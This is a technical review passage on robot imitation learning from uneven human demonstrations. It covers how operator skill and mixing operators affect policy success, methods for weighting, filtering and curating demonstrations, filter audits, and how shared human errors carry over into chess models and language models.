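They trained 768 policies with memory on Square and 216 on Can, using between 10 and 100 demonstrations and varying the share from the Worse operators. They tested each policy from the same 100 starting positions and recorded when it first succeeded, up to a limit of 200 seconds. They then fitted a line for each kind of set,

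$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = c + \beta \ln N,$$

where q is the success rate, N is the number of demonstrations, and q/(1 − q) is the odds of success. The slope β is the same for every kind of set, but the intercept c differs. Setting the all-Better line at N equal to the other set's line at kN gives

$$k = \exp\!\Big(\frac{c_{\text{Better}} - c_{\text{other}}}{\beta}\Big).$$

The average slope on Square was about 1.58. Suppose an all-Worse set gives half the odds of success of an all-Better set of the same size, for instance a success rate of 38% instead of 55%. The intercepts then differ by ln 2, or 0.69, and k is exp(0.69/1.58), or about 1.55. Guo and colleagues measured the same value on Square with a time limit of 25 seconds. At this value, about 62 Worse demonstrations give the same success rate as 40 Better ones.

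The multiple of 1.55 is an average over the data set sizes they tested. The lines for sets with Worse demonstrations were somewhat flatter than the all-Better line, and by one estimate this would make the multiple 31% larger at 100 demonstrations than at 12. So it would be risky to apply 1.55 to a data set of thousands.

### How much of the damage is slowness

The 25-second limit comes from robomimic, and 13 of the 100 Worse demonstrations on Square run past it. A policy that copied one of these perfectly would count as a failure. Because Guo and colleagues recorded the time of each success, they could apply longer limits to the same runs:

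| Time limit | All-Worse multiple on Square | All-Worse multiple on Can |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| 40 seconds | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| 100 seconds | 1.11 | 1.61 |
| 200 seconds | 1.08 | 1.58 |

On Square, policies trained only on Worse demonstrations score lower mostly because they finish late. With 100 demonstrations, their success rate rises from 35% within 25 seconds to 52% within 100 seconds, while that of policies trained only on Better demonstrations barely changes, from 55% to 57%. The gap also shrank for diffusion policies, a newer type that generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. Within 100 seconds, those trained on 100 Worse demonstrations succeeded 75% of the time and those trained on 100 Better ones 76%.

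On Can, extra time closes only about a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Policies trained on the Worse operators' recordings of this task are therefore less successful as well as slower.

On Square, policies trained on Worse demonstrations succeed late partly because they copy the operators' slow pace and partly because they, like the operators, make errors and then repair them. When a policy succeeded with a single grasp, the time from grasp to success was about twice as long after training on Worse demonstrations as after training on Better ones. In the demonstrations themselves, it was 1.7 times as long. Roughly half of the late successes by policies trained only on Worse demonstrations involved losing the nut or grasping it again. The Worse operators had to grasp again in about 19% of their recordings, compared with 2% for the Better operators.

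The two Worse operators paused for 5% and 11% of their recorded time, but policies trained on 100 of their demonstrations paused more, for 22%. That figure includes failed runs, in which a stuck robot may stand still until time runs out. This fits the idea that a policy can turn a brief human pause into a long one.

Slowness still matters to anyone who pays for a robot's time. With the 100-second limit, the all-Worse policies achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of running time. Slow demonstrations also cost more to record. On Square, a Worse demonstration lasts 1.93 times as long as a Better one, so recording 62 Worse demonstrations in place of 40 Better ones takes about three times as long. Ignoring other costs, this saves money only if the Worse operators earn less than a third of the Better operators' hourly pay, or less than 47% of it with the 100-second limit.

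### Mixing operators costs extra demonstrations

If each demonstration kept its value in a mixed set, a half-and-half set would fall between the two groups. On Square within 25 seconds, a Worse demonstration is worth 1/1.55 of a Better one, so the expected multiple is given by

$$\frac{1}{k_{\text{expected}}} = 0.5 + \frac{0.5}{1.55} \approx 0.82,$$

which makes it about 1.22. The multiple that Guo and colleagues measured was 1.37. To match 40 Better demonstrations, a mixed set should need 49 but actually needs about 55. They call the difference, which averages 13%, the excess, and put it between 6% and 21% with 95% confidence. It stayed at 13% to 14% for every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, so slow policies can't explain it. On Can the excess was 9%. With diffusion policies it was also positive, but that experiment was too small to rule out zero.

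On Square, with 100 demonstrations, the policy trained on the mixed set succeeded within 100 seconds 47% of the time, compared with 52% for the all-Worse set. So replacing half of the weak operators' recordings with strong ones made the policy less successful. This reversal is less certain than the excess, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from one to nine percentage points, and with 24 demonstrations policies trained on the two sets did equally well within 100 seconds.

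Weak recordings that a team already has can still be worth using. The comparison above keeps the total number of demonstrations fixed, but when Guo and colleagues added Worse demonstrations to an existing Better set, success rose at every size they tried. Measured by success within 25 seconds, adding 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones helped about as much as adding 18 more Better ones would have.

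### Why mixing might hurt

The way training samples the demonstrations is an obvious possible cause of the excess. Robomimic's software draws short sequences from all the recordings, so longer recordings contribute more of them. In a set on Square where half the demonstrations are Worse, that half supplies 66% of the training sequences. Counting each group by its share of sequences instead of demonstrations cuts the excess within 25 seconds from 13% to 6%, but the excess within 100 seconds is still 11%.

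To test this directly, Guo and colleagues trained another 576 policies, half with the original sampling method and half with every demonstration equally likely to be selected, regardless of length. The excess within 25 seconds was 15% with the original method and 14% with equal chances. The excess therefore occurs without the extra weight on long recordings, although the uncertainty is large enough that this weight could still contribute a little. No reweighting of the two groups' separate values could explain a mixed set that does worse than both. Training for twice as long didn't remove the excess either.

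Guo and colleagues say their results are consistent with an explanation from earlier work, that operators act at different speeds. In the same state, a fast operator lowers the gripper quickly and a slow one lowers it gently. Both actions are correct, but the learner must fit both. This is a milder form of the problem with drivers who pass an obstacle on different sides, and it fits Belkhale and colleagues' argument that inconsistent actions make a data set harder to learn from.

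Mixing demonstrations from two good operators also lowered success. The odds of success within 25 seconds were on average 1.9 times as high with 40 demonstrations from one Better operator as with 20 from each. For the Worse operators, the factor was only 1.3. This fits the speed explanation, because policies trained on the two Better operators separately took 7.6 and 11.2 seconds to succeed, while those trained on the two Worse operators took 18.5 and 18.8. But by the same explanation, pairing a Better operator with a Worse one should lower success the most. Such pairs lowered it about as much on average as pairing the two Better operators, after adjusting for how good each operator's recordings were on their own.

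The number of people in the data may therefore matter more than the difference in skill between them. Each person approaches and holds the nut in their own way, so adding people to a dataset of fixed size adds more ways and leaves fewer recordings of each. The experiments can't separate these two effects, because adding people always reduced the number of demonstrations per person.

The finding that a crowd of demonstrators can outvote each member's mistakes came from a case with one right answer, where people were wrong in different ways. On Square, by contrast, several ways of moving the nut work, so operators can disagree without anybody being wrong. More operators help cancel out errors, but they also bring more correct alternatives for the policy to confuse.

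### Two tasks and four operators

The measurements cover two simulated tasks in which the policy received the exact positions of the objects. A real robot usually has to find the objects in camera images, and differences in operators' styles may matter more or less in that case. Only the Square results were checked thoroughly.

The bigger limitation is that there were only two operators in each group. The confidence intervals show only how much the results would vary if Guo and colleagues retrained the policies on recordings by the same four people. Other operators could give different results, since people within a group may differ a lot. In a small comparison on Square with 40 demonstrations each, the two Worse operators' recordings had multiples of 2.53 and 1.41 relative to a typical single Better operator. One Okay operator's recordings had a multiple of 1.58, so they were worth less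 than those of the stronger Worse operator.

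## Weighting demonstrators and filtering demonstrations

If some recordings are worth less than others, the obvious response is to give them less weight in training. Ordinary behaviour cloning counts every recorded decision equally. A weighted version minimises

$$\sum_{(s,a)} -w(s,a)\,\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where w(s, a) is a number between 0 and 1. A decision with a weight of 0.5 counts half as much as one with a weight of 1, and a weight of 0 removes it. Curation is the special case in which all the decisions in a demonstration get the same weight, either 0 or 1.

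Choosing the weights is the hard part when nobody has marked the mistakes. Some methods base them on how well the demonstrations agree with each other, and others on the results of trial runs or on a few demonstrations known to be good. The source of the weights largely determines which errors a method can remove.

### Agreement with an earlier policy

Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, get the weights from the learner itself. They first train a policy by behaviour cloning. They then train a new policy, weighting each recorded action by the probability the first policy gave it, and repeat with the new policy supplying the weights. A rare action gets a low weight, so the next policy takes it even more rarely.

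Suppose drivers brake in 60% of the recordings of some kind of state and coast in 40%. The first policy learns these frequencies. In the second round, braking has a total weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and coasting has 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the new policy brakes 69% of the time. After the third round it brakes 77% of the time, and after the tenth 98%. If the policy can match the weighted frequencies exactly, round t gives

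$$\pi_t(a \mid s) \propto p(a \mid s)^t,$$

where p(a | s) is the share of recordings that show action a. This is the same as sampling from an ordinary cloned policy at a temperature of 1/t. Repeated weighting is therefore a gradual majority vote, and it works only where the right action is the most common one. In the running example, the second round removes nearly all the slips away from the stop signs, but at the stop signs it raises the share of failures to stop from 80% to 94%.

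Novices can violate the majority condition without sharing a misconception. Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, point out that a person who struggles with the controls may return to the same state many times. If they record a wrong action on each visit, wrong actions can outnumber right ones in that state, even if most people got it right the first time.

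They tested the idea on recordings by 15 people who had never used a robot. For each of five tasks, failed attempts by these novices made up 20% of the demonstrations, and the rest came from experts. Policies trained with Sasaki and Yamashina's weighting succeeded between 0% and 22% of the time, depending on the task. A policy with memory, trained by ordinary cloning, did at least as well on every task and reached 71% on the easiest. But the weighted policies had no memory, and nobody had tuned their settings, so the comparison is weak evidence about the weighting.

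A second test compared the methods on three simulated walking and running tasks, using the same kind of network for both. Five of the 25 demonstrations contained random actions, which a vote should handle well. The weighted policy still scored lower than the ordinary one on all three tasks, for instance 2,414 against 4,435 with a four-legged robot. These results come from the developers of a rival method, and poor settings may explain them.

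### One weight for each demonstration

The rival method, BED, gives each demonstration a single weight and learns the weights together with a policy. In its simplest form, it minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,e_i + k\Big(m|D| - \sum_i w_i\Big)^2,$$

where eᵢ is the policy's average squared error on demonstration i, |D| is the number of demonstrations and m is the share that the engineer believes to be correct. The first term lowers the weight of demonstrations that the policy predicts badly. The second, whose strength k the engineer sets, stops all the weights from falling to zero. At the end, BED rounds each weight to 0 or 1 and discards the demonstrations with a 0. The version in the main experiments also penalises unusual paths.

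Removing the demonstrations that BED flagged raised the success rate of the policy with memory from 23% to 52% on robomimic's Square task. On a real robot that had to close a drawer, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. However, a single expert recorded all the correct demonstrations for four of the five tasks (all but Square), so BED could do well on those four by separating that expert's style from everyone else's.

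Sojib and Begum assume that correct demonstrations outnumber incorrect ones and are more alike. They also tested failures that an expert had recorded on purpose, which were efficient and regular. On the Can task, BED kept 13 of 30 deliberate failures and four of 30 novice failures, so this kind of filter detects clumsy failures more easily than efficient, regular ones.

### Estimating each person's skill

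A method can also use information about who made each recording. *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) assumes that demonstrator k chooses an action a from the ideal policy but may carry out a different action u. The probability p_ω(u | s, a, k) describes how k's actions in state s depart from the intended ones. An expert's u is usually close to a, but an amateur's often isn't.

Neither the intended actions nor anyone's skill appears in the data, so the method estimates skill together with a reward function r_φ, which gives a high score to actions the ideal policy would take. Its model of a recording is

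$$p(\text{recording}) \propto p(k)\,p(s_1)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, u_t) \int e^{r_\phi(s_t,a)}\,p_\omega(u_t \mid s_t, a, k)\,da.$$

The integral runs over every action the person might have intended. Training adjusts φ and ω so that the model fits the recordings as closely as possible. A new policy then learns by trial and error to earn a high estimated reward. Tangkaratt and colleagues use this approach because the policy can also learn through practice what to do in states that the demonstrators never visited. But the learner needs a simulator or a robot that can practise safely.

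A simplified case shows the benefit of knowing demonstrators' skill. Suppose one driver's steering varies around the correct angle with a standard deviation of 1° and another's with a standard deviation of 3°. The plain average of one recording from each has a typical error of about 1.6°, which is worse than using the steadier driver alone. The best weighted average gives the steadier driver nine times the weight and has a typical error of about 0.95°, so the weaker driver's recording helps slightly. Tangkaratt and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones in simulated control tasks when the demonstrators differed in skill.

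But the method infers the reward from the same actions it uses to estimate skill. If most drivers roll through stop signs, a reward for rolling through explains most of the data, and the method probably rates the few drivers who stop as less skilled.

ILEED, which Beliaev and colleagues published in 2022, also estimates each demonstrator's expertise. Sojib and Begum object that it doesn't allow for changes in expertise over time, although novices improve as they get used to the controls.

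### An action that nobody recorded

A weight between 0 and 1 lets a learner imitate a recorded action or ignore it. Counterfactual Behavior Cloning (Sagheb and Losey) also lets the learner imitate a different action that the person might have meant to take. For each recorded state-action pair (s, a), it defines a set C(s, a) of actions the person might have meant, called counterfactual actions. Ordinary behaviour cloning is the special case where C(s, a) = {a} and every pair has a weight of 1. Weighting methods keep C(s, a) = {a} and change only the weight.

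Suppose an operator means to press "up" on a controller but hits "left", the button next to it. A weighting method can at best reduce this recording's influence. If C(s, a) also contains "up", the learner can use the same recording as evidence for "up".

This approach suits errors that are close to the intended action, and it keeps data that a filter would discard. It doesn't by itself show which way to correct an error. If the set for a rolling stop includes a full stop because the two are similar, the set for a full stop also includes a rolling stop, so the sets give no reason to prefer the full stop when most drivers make rolling stops.

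### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

All these methods look for mistakes in the recordings. Another option is to run the trained policy and find out which recordings caused its failures. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) does this with influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

Take a recorded decision (s, a) and a decision (s′, a′) that the robot made in a trial run. With the log loss, the influence of the first on the second is

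$$\psi = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a' \mid s')^{\top}\, G^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and G is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Each gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that action more likely. If ψ is positive, giving the recorded decision more weight would make the robot more likely to repeat what it did in the trial.

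The score of a whole demonstration ξ combines these influences with the outcomes of the trial runs τ:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{H} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\ \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \psi\Big],$$

where R(τ) is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Curation then takes four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it 100 times in simulation, or 25 times on a real robot, and note which runs succeed.
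3. Compute each demonstration's score from its influence on the actions in these runs.
4. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and train again.

The same scores can also be used to pick the most useful recordings from a new batch. Action probabilities are hard to compute for diffusion policies, so Agia and colleagues instead use a quantity based on the size of the network's noise predictions. The calculation takes about as much computation as training the policy.

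In one experiment with CUPID, a robot had to move a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations the operator slid the bin into place, and in 40 the operator picked it up and repositioned it first. All 120 succeeded. Changing the weight distribution inside the bin then made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed in every run. After curation with CUPID, the robot picked the bin up more often, and its success rate rose to 84–88% (21 to 22 of 25 runs).

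Two in three demonstrators chose sliding, so a majority vote would have kept it. DemInf, a filter that favors varied but predictable demonstrations, also kept it because the sliding recordings were more regular. CUPID could reject sliding despite the majority because the failed runs supplied information that wasn't in the recordings.

### Learning a filter from trial runs

Demo-SCORE (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025, *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*) also uses trial runs but needs no influence functions. It is designed for demonstrations that all succeed but differ in how well a robot can copy them. For example, a person may pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but a robot that tries the same grip often drops it.

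The method runs the policy at several stages of its training. On the runs from each stage except the last, it trains a small classifier q to predict, from a single state, whether the run will succeed. It keeps the classifier that does best on the runs from the last stage, since a classifier can easily memorise the peculiarities of one stage. Each demonstration then gets the average prediction over its T states,

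$$\bar q = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(\text{success} \mid s_t),$$

and the method discards it unless this average is above the classifier's average over the states in its own training runs. Fewer than 100 trial runs can be enough. Chen and colleagues report that the final policy's success rate was 15 to 35 percentage points higher than that of a policy trained on all the demonstrations.

The classifier takes states as input, not actions, so it can misclassify a difficult situation as a bad demonstration. Agia and colleagues tested this with a robot that pulled a book from a shelf. If a second book lay on top, the robot had to pull vertically to avoid knocking it down. In the recordings, a white background usually went with a horizontal pull, and the policy learned to rely on the background. It then pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when a second book lay on top, and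 succeeded in only 44% of runs.

The failures happened when there was a book on top, so Demo-SCORE appears to have attributed them to the book. A filter that makes this mistake removes the demonstrations that show how to handle the book on top. CUPID instead removed horizontal pulls in front of a white background and raised success to 84%. Demo-SCORE couldn't be used on the recycling bin because the policy never succeeded, so the classifier had no successes to compare with the failures. Both comparisons come from the CUPID paper, and the tasks were chosen in the expectation that this weakness would matter.

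### Comparison with a few good demonstrations

Lee and colleagues' method needs no trial runs if the engineer already has a few demonstrations of the desired behaviour. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, compute the gradient of log π(a | s) for each recorded decision and divide it by its length to get a direction g(s, a). The score of a decision is its closest match among the decisions in the good demonstrations V:

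$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a') \in V} g(s',a')^{\top} g(s,a).$$

A score near 1 means that training on this decision would move the network's weights in almost the same direction as training on one of the good ones. The method averages the scores within each demonstration and keeps the N demonstrations with the highest averages.

Taking the maximum matters because a demonstration contains different kinds of movement. A good recording of carrying a can is little help in judging whether another recording shows a good way to grasp it, so averaging over all of V adds noise. Keeping whole demonstrations also matters, because when Lee and colleagues selected single decisions, they got too many moments of grasping and too few of reaching for the object.

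They tested the method on the robomimic data in which an operator placed the can correctly 100 times and threw it out of reach 100 times. With ten good demonstrations for comparison, 99.4% of the decisions the method kept came from successful recordings. The policy trained on them succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best earlier method they tried. On a real robot grasping a banana, where 40 of the 100 recordings were failures, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%.

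The researchers gave the method more help than a typical engineer could. They set N to the true number of successful demonstrations. In the simulated task, they also cut the reaching movements from the ten good demonstrations, because the good and bad recordings were identical up to the grasp. In another test, where a robot opened a cabinet, they replaced the known good demonstrations with 20 trial runs, five of which had succeeded. They scored each recording by how closely it matched the successes minus how closely it matched the failures, and the resulting policy still did better than one trained on all the recordings.

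### When removing demonstrations makes the policy worse

Agia and colleagues tested curation on three robomimic tasks with 300 demonstrations each, recorded by operators of different skill. On Transport, in which two arms work together, their best policy was trained on fewer than a third of the demonstrations and did better than the published diffusion policy trained on all of them. On Lift, in which the arm only has to pick up a block, about 15% of the data was enough to reach the best performance. On Square, removing almost any demonstration lowered success.

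The result on Square agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that adding weak operators' recordings to a fixed set of good ones raised success on the same task. Lift differs because a diffusion policy learns it easily and most of the recordings are redundant, so curation saves data there but may not improve the policy. Agia and colleagues suggest that curation helps most in complex tasks that require precision, but with so few tasks this is only a guess.

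People's judgements of quality only partly predicted which demonstrations would train good policies. DemInf kept more of the demonstrations that robomimic labels as high quality than CUPID did, but policies trained on CUPID's selection did as well or better. A mixture of CUPID's score and a measure of consistency did best on the robomimic tasks, and in three of five comparisons it beat selection by the true quality labels. The same mixture failed on the recycling bin task because the consistency measure favoured sliding.

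Demo-SCORE's threshold determines how many demonstrations it removes, but the engineer has to choose that number for CUPID and for Lee and colleagues' method. Lee and colleagues recommend trying several numbers, which means training and testing a policy for each.

### Planting defects to test the filters

Many filters score a recording by its smoothness, its length or its distance from other recordings, which takes fewer resources than using trial runs or gradients. Bedi tested such filters in three 2026 preprints by adding known defects to simulated demonstrations and running the filters without the labels.

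He measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a filter ranks a randomly chosen clean demonstration above a randomly chosen defective one. A perfect filter scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a filter that ranks every pair the wrong way round scores 0. He also measures the success rate of a policy trained on the demonstrations that the filter keeps.

The first audit, *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026), used a simple simulation of picking up an object and carrying it to a goal. A program supplied the clean demonstrations, and 40% of each data set was defective. In one data set, the defects were small, such as shaky movements or recordings cut short. In the other, the gripper opened while the arm was carrying the object and dropped it. Every policy trained on 150 demonstrations, so the size of the set a filter kept couldn't affect its results.

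For the small defects, the best filter was an isolation forest, which flags recordings with unusual summary statistics. It had an AUROC of 0.97, and curating the data with it raised the policy's success rate from 55.3% to 71.3%, close to the 72.0% reached with clean data. But success rates varied a lot between training runs, and each filter had only three.

For the dropped objects, the isolation forest was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.54. Smoothness had an AUROC of 0.24, so it usually rated defective recordings above clean ones. The best filter compared each recording, including the path of the arm, with its nearest neighbours. Its AUROC was 0.86, and it raised success from 36.0% to 48.0%, which closed 45% of the gap to the 62.7% reached with clean data. Another filter, which compared each path with the typical path in the whole data set, had an AUROC of 0.76 but raised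 success to only 37.3%.

Bedi attributes the difference to averaging, which removes small wobbles but not an error that recurs in the same part of the task. Most of the demonstrations were clean, so a policy that took the most common action might have done better than one that averages. He also acknowledges choosing the two kinds of defect so that one would show up in the action statistics and the other only in the path. The failure of filters that use only actions is therefore partly a result of how he chose the defects.

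### The best detector and a nearly useless policy

The second audit, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026), used a more realistic simulator, in which an arm puts a bowl on a plate. Of the 80 demonstrations, 64 were defective because the gripper opened too early during the lift. Each filter kept the 60 demonstrations it ranked highest.

| Filter | AUROC | Success after curation |
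|---|---|---|
| Time at which the gripper opens | 0.80 | 13.3% |
| Gripper timing combined with smoothness | 0.76 | 91.1% |
| Distance to nearest clean neighbours | 0.71 | 58.9% |
| Similarity to the average clean path | 0.64 | 90.0% |
| Smoothness | 0.45 | 63.3% |
| Isolation forest | 0.44 | 3.3% |
| Low variation in actions | 0.28 | 77.8% |

The policy succeeded 3.3% of the time when trained without curation and 93.3% of the time when trained on only the 16 clean demonstrations. The filter that was best at detection produced the second-worst policy. Across the seven filters, the rank correlation between detection performance and policy success is about 0.07, though seven filters are too few to measure it precisely.

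The rule of keeping 60 demonstrations partly explains this. Only 16 were clean, so even a perfect filter would have kept at least 44 defective ones, or 73% of those kept, compared with 80% before curation. The results depended mostly on which defective recordings a filter kept. Bedi found that the gripper-timing filter tended to keep defective recordings in which the gripper opened late and discarded some clean ones.

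Surprisingly, a policy trained on a set in which at least 73% of demonstrations were defective succeeded 90% of the time. This is possibly because even a defective recording shows the gripper staying closed for much of the lift and opening only once, at a point that varies. The right action could then still be the most common one in most states, even though most demonstrations contain the error. Small changes in the data might determine whether the policy learns the right action or the error. The nearest-neighbour filter's results are consistent with this, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points across three training runs.

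Three of the filters in the table also used demonstrations already known to be clean, which an engineer may not have. These were the isolation forest and the two filters that compare paths or neighbours. Without clean demonstrations, each recording could be compared with the overall average, but in a set that is 80% defective, this would probably favour the defective ones.

The audit also found that differences in recording length can make filters seem better at detecting defects than they are. The simulator stopped successful recordings after about 325 steps but let defective ones run to 500. Before Bedi corrected for this, five filters had a perfect AUROC of 1, mostly because their scores reflected recording length. When he cut every recording to 324 steps, one of the five fell to 0.5 and another to 0.44.

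### Scoring each phase separately

An early release affects only the lift, so it seems sensible to score each phase of a task with whichever filter suits it best. Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, tried this on three tasks with the same defect and the same 80% share of defective recordings. He divided each recording into approach, descent, lift and transport, and averaged its ranks in the four phases. For comparison, he used one filter in all four phases, and one filter on the whole recording. These are the average success rates over five training runs:

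| Training data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations only | 93.3% | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| One filter on the whole recording | 92.0% | 58.0% | 30.7% |
| The same filter in every phase | 91.3% | 83.3% | 48.0% |
| A different filter for each phase | 86.0% | 78.0% | 22.7% |
| No curation | 10.7% | 64.0% | 13.3% |

Choosing a filter for each phase was never the best approach. Bedi explains that three of the four phases contain no defect, so their ranks dilute the useful one. For example, on a scale where 1 is best, a defective recording might rank 0.1 in the lift and 0.6 in each of the other phases, while a clean recording ranks 0.9 in the lift and 0.3 in each of the others. The defective recording then averages 0.475 and the clean one 0.45, so the defective recording ranks higher overall.

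The differences between strategies are uncertain, though. On Task 2, the five policies trained after filtering whole recordings succeeded 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100% of the time. On average they did worse than policies trained without any curation. Bedi's results also show that every phase had the same best filter in two tasks, although he says that none did. The audit is good evidence that scoring by phase isn't a reliable improvement, but much weaker evidence about which of the other two strategies to prefer.

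All three audits have a single author and test planted defects in a few simulated pick-and-place tasks. In real data, usually fewer than 80% of demonstrations are bad, and the defects are more varied. The audits' main recommendation, to judge a filter by the policy it produces, doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and the CUPID experiments support it independently.

### Errors that look normal

Filtering out unusual recordings may not improve the policy, because it can discard rare but correct actions and keep common errors. Dropping the recordings with the highest loss has the same problem. A rolling stop would pass most of the filters in the audits because it is smoother than a full stop, takes less time, and resembles what most other drivers do. At the stop signs in the running example, a filter based on any of these qualities would tend to remove the ten full stops first.

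Removing whole demonstrations also works poorly when nearly all of them contain the error. Suppose a trip passes five stop signs and the driver rolls through each with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. Only about one trip in 3,000 contains five full stops. Even with a perfect detector, filtering would either discard nearly all the data, including the good driving between junctions, or keep trips that contain the error. If some drivers habitually stop, there are more clean trips to keep, but they come from a few people. Lee and colleagues list the inability to use the good parts of a demonstration as a limitation of their method.

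Methods that use trial runs can go against the majority, as in the recycling bin example, but only if the error makes a run fail. A car that rolls through an empty junction arrives safely and slightly earlier. If the only test is whether the car arrived, CUPID and Demo-SCORE would count the run as a success, which gives no grounds for removing the recordings that taught the car to roll.

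## What happens when most demonstrators make the same error

If no filter removes the rolling stops, the policy learns from them. In the running example, the drivers failed to stop in 40 of the 50 decisions at stop signs. A policy that always takes its most likely action fails to stop in all 50, but it makes none of the drivers' 60 errors on the rest of the road.

| | Wrong at stop signs (of 50) | Wrong elsewhere (of 950) | Overall accuracy |
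|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, or a policy at temperature 1 | 40 | 60 | 90% |
| Policy at temperature 0.5 | 47 | 4 | 95% |
| Greedy policy | 50 | 0 | 95% |

The greedy policy halves the total number of errors because it removes 60 slips and adds only 10 failures to stop. Whether it drives better than people depends on how much harm each error does, which the average error rate doesn't measure. If a failure to stop does more than six times as much harm as a typical slip, the policy does more harm than the drivers did.

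The greedy policy would look even better if it were tested on new recordings of the same drivers. If the new recordings have the same frequencies, it matches 930 of 1,000 decisions, 890 away from stop signs and 40 at them. A policy that was right everywhere would match only 900, because at stop signs it would agree with just the ten full stops. The policy that never stops at a stop sign would therefore score higher than the one that always does.

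More data doesn't help either. By the bound used earlier for majority votes, the chance that at least half of the stop-sign recordings show full stops by luck is at most 17% with ten recordings, about one in 8,000 with 50, and one in 10³⁸ with 500.

### How many independent people a crowd is worth

People's mistakes can also be partly shared, with each person's errors only somewhat related to everyone else's. Suppose n people record a steering angle, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

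$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big).$$

Without correlation it would be σ²/n. The n people are therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 people are worth about ten. A million people are also worth about ten, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. If each driver's steering wobbles by 2°, the average of 1,000 independent recordings is typically within 0.06° of the right angle, but at a correlation of 0.1 the typical error is 0.64°.

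The formula applies to averages when all demonstrators' errors have the same variance and every pair of errors has the same correlation. It describes how far the average strays from its expected value, so it doesn't include a constant error that all demonstrators share.

For a vote, the formula gives the spread in the share of wrong votes but not the chance that the wrong side wins. Suppose each of 1,000 drivers is wrong 30% of the time. On 10% of occasions they all copy the same person, and otherwise they choose independently. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.1. The vote fails about 3% of the time, when the person they copy is wrong, and adding more drivers wouldn't reduce that. Ten independent drivers with the same error rate would fail 15% of the time, counting ties as failures, so "worth ten people" can be a poor guide to how often a majority is wrong.

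In the running example, the errors in two recordings from the same randomly chosen kind of state have a correlation of about 0.29, only because the error rate is much higher at stop signs than elsewhere. By the formula, the 50 recordings of each kind of state are equivalent to about three independent ones. But within any one kind of state the errors are independent, so a majority vote of the 50 recordings is almost certain to be right in 19 kinds of state and wrong at stop signs. A single correlation for the whole data set hides this difference, as does a single noise rate.

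### Predicting human mistakes in chess

How much this matters in practice depends on whether people make the same mistakes. Chess offers good evidence because many players have faced the same positions. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* trained the Maia networks to predict the moves people actually play, each on games from one of nine rating bands, and tested each network on about 500,000 positions from every band. Each network predicted best near the rating it had trained on, so players of similar strength have habits in common that stronger and weaker players don't share.

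Weakening an ordinary chess engine did not reproduce these habits. The team tested Stockfish with 15 different limits on search depth and found that the deeper versions better predicted the moves of almost all players, even weak ones, so a version that plays as badly as a beginner evidently makes different mistakes.

The team also trained a network to predict whether a player was about to make a serious mistake, and another to predict whether a large share of players would make one in positions that hundreds of them had faced. Both did clearly better than simpler methods, so serious mistakes depend partly on the position. But players who find the same position difficult can still choose different wrong moves, so a majority vote wouldn't necessarily fail.

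Other evidence suggests that some of the wrong moves do coincide. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of teams that combine Maia with another chess program, compared Maia's moves with those of Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself. Maia preferred captures and checks, as people are known to do, and it chose fewer moves at the edges of the board. It did not show the human reluctance to move pieces backwards. So a network that imitates many players picks up most, but not all, of the biases that the study examined.

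Human mistakes also have a large random part. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a later version that uses one network for all skill levels, reports that every model it tested predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones. It attributes this to people trying to avoid mistakes, which makes good moves more predictable and bad ones more random. This mixture of shared and random mistakes would explain why the network trained on 1100-rated players plays better than they do but still makes human-like blunders.

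### Common falsehoods in text

A language model learns to predict the next word of text that people wrote, so every writer is a demonstrator. If most writers repeat the same misconception, the most likely continuation is false. TruthfulQA, published in 2021, is a test for this problem. Krestnikov (2026) cites it in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* as showing that models reproduce falsehoods common among people. Companies now train models further on people's ratings of the models' answers, so a current chatbot's answer about a popular myth no longer shows what imitation alone produces.

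Nobody knows exactly how often each claim appears in a model's training text, so Krestnikov built data in which he controlled the frequencies. He trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the data, while in the other they followed the same false rule for all problems of the same type.

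He then added up the probability that the model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution his program could have produced, and calculated the correct solution's share:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}.$$

A model that only copies the frequencies in the data scores 50%. Models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a false rule. Krestnikov attributes the score below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter, since shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. The models thus had a modest preference for correct solutions over ones with random errors, but no preference for them over ones that followed a false rule.

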